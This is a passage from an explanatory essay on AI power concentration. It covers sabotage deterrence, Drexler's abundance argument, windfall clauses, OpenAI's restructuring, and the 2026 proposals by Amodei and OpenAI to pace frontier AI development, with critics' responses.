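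Sabotage may not achieve much either. If the leader is six months ahead and each successful attack sets it back two months, a rival needs three to catch up. The leader can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and it will guard them better after the first attack. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that leaves the attacker far worse off than coming second in AI would.

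The threat could have some effect even if it wasn't certain to work. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of war might prefer to negotiate, or at least to share enough that its rivals did not feel desperate. But it might instead hide its work and speed it up. Much depends on how fast AI improves, because rivals need time to notice an intelligence explosion and agree on a response.

A company could not deter anyone in this way, because it has nothing to retaliate with. If foreign states sabotaged leading developers, the developers would need protection from their own governments, which would probably want control in return.

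### Whether a winner would want to share

All this assumes that the winner wants exclusive control. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that abundance should weaken that desire. One side can gain only at the other's expense when resources are fixed. But if resources are about to grow enormously, both sides can have far more than they have now, and fighting over how to divide them puts that gain at risk.

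Suppose two equal powers' combined wealth is about to grow a thousandfold. If they share it equally, each becomes 1,000 times as rich, which is about ten doublings. If one takes everything, it becomes 2,000 times as rich, which is one more doubling. If a power values each doubling equally and losing a fight would leave it where it started, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above about 91%.

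Abundance would also make generosity cheap. World output is now around $100 trillion a year. Giving each of 8 billion people $100,000 a year would take eight times that, but only 8% of world output if it grew a hundredfold.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI developers commit to such sharing in advance, by signing a binding agreement to give away part of any profits large enough to be a substantial share of world output. Signing costs little while such profits are unlikely and nobody knows who will earn them. If a clause took 20% of profits above 1% of world output (about $1 trillion), a company with $5 trillion in annual profit would owe $800 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing at its present profits.

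OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the investors' caps was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It abolished the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. That may be a good deal for the foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful. But if profits are gigantic, which is the case that matters here, the old rule would have given the foundation every additional dollar once investors had reached their caps, while the new one gives it about a quarter, before any extra shares. It is easiest to promise to share the gains from extreme success when that success looks remote, and OpenAI changed its promise as success came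 closer. Anthropic's founders have made charitable pledges, but these are not legally binding.

Even a company that honoured a windfall clause would keep control of its AI. Power over others does not become abundant when goods do, because two people who want opposite laws cannot both have their way. In the example of the two equal powers, a ruler who cared only about their share of power would fight rather than accept a certain half if they thought their chance of winning the whole was above 50%. 80,000 Hours accepts that people in a highly concentrated world might be much richer than anyone is today, if those in charge allowed it, and still have no say in how they were governed. Rulers whom nobody could threaten would have less reason to be brutal, but they would also have no practical need to keep their promises.

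Abundance also does not remove fear as a motive. A leader might gladly share its wealth but withhold its best AI in case a rival used it to build weapons. Drexler's case is therefore stronger for sharing goods than for sharing power, unless the parties can find a way to make each other safe.

### The 2026 proposals to slow development

The leading developers have themselves asked for limits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

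The law would let the government block a model's release and also its training or use inside the company. This would make it harder for a leader to get far ahead with a model it never sold, particularly if evaluators were there to notice. It would also give officials a great deal of power. A government that blocked every developer except one would itself create a monopoly. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of AI risk is so immature, but would still rather trust the government than the companies.

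Amodei would also let American states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both. These policies would leave state governments and courts able to restrain a leading AI company that had captured the federal government.

The proposed waiting period bears most directly on a technical lead. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 January and its rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. With a 90-day wait, the leader can start using its model for research in early April. If the rule exempts the rival because its model only matches an existing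 one, both start at the same time and the leader loses the research advantage from that model. If the rival has to wait until July, the leader keeps its three-month lead.

A rule that slowed AI progress would shrink the leader's advantage even if its lead in months stayed the same. If the rule lengthened the time AI capability took to double from one month to two, a six-month lead would mean an eightfold advantage instead of a 64-fold one.

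The likely effect is smaller than that. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both are middle estimates from wide ranges. Chinese developers, who would not be subject to the law, are four to nine months behind by most measures. If they kept up their pace, a two-month delay would shrink the American lead by between a fifth and a half. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because a slower leader would give them less to copy. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

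Anthropic has also accepted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay full automation of research by two weeks. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, but other research continued, so the resulting delay in Lifland's model is two or three days. Anthropic has so far given up very little of whatever lead it has.

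Critics suspect that the proposals would help the company making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models can't.

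Sacks has a point about newcomers, but its strength depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's testing requirements apply to frontier models, so a business that adapts a small open model might never have to meet them. Fixed costs would do little to protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, which can afford them just as easily. If the law entrenched anyone, it would be several large companies. A waiting period that applied to all of them might even hurt whichever was ahead.

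OpenAI proposed a different approach on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough before going past each limit. Followers could catch up while the leader waited, as they would at a natural ceiling on technology. The leader might then compete by running more copies, so a lead in chips would matter more and a lead in research less. But if each company could move on as soon as its own safeguards passed, the first to pass would get a new head start. The statement also describes competition as a way to prevent concentrated power. A limit would support that aim only if it applied to secret internal models as well as the ones on sale.

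None of this was law by early December. Companies had reached a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new legislation or real enforcement. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the incoming Congress want stricter rules. A bill would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.
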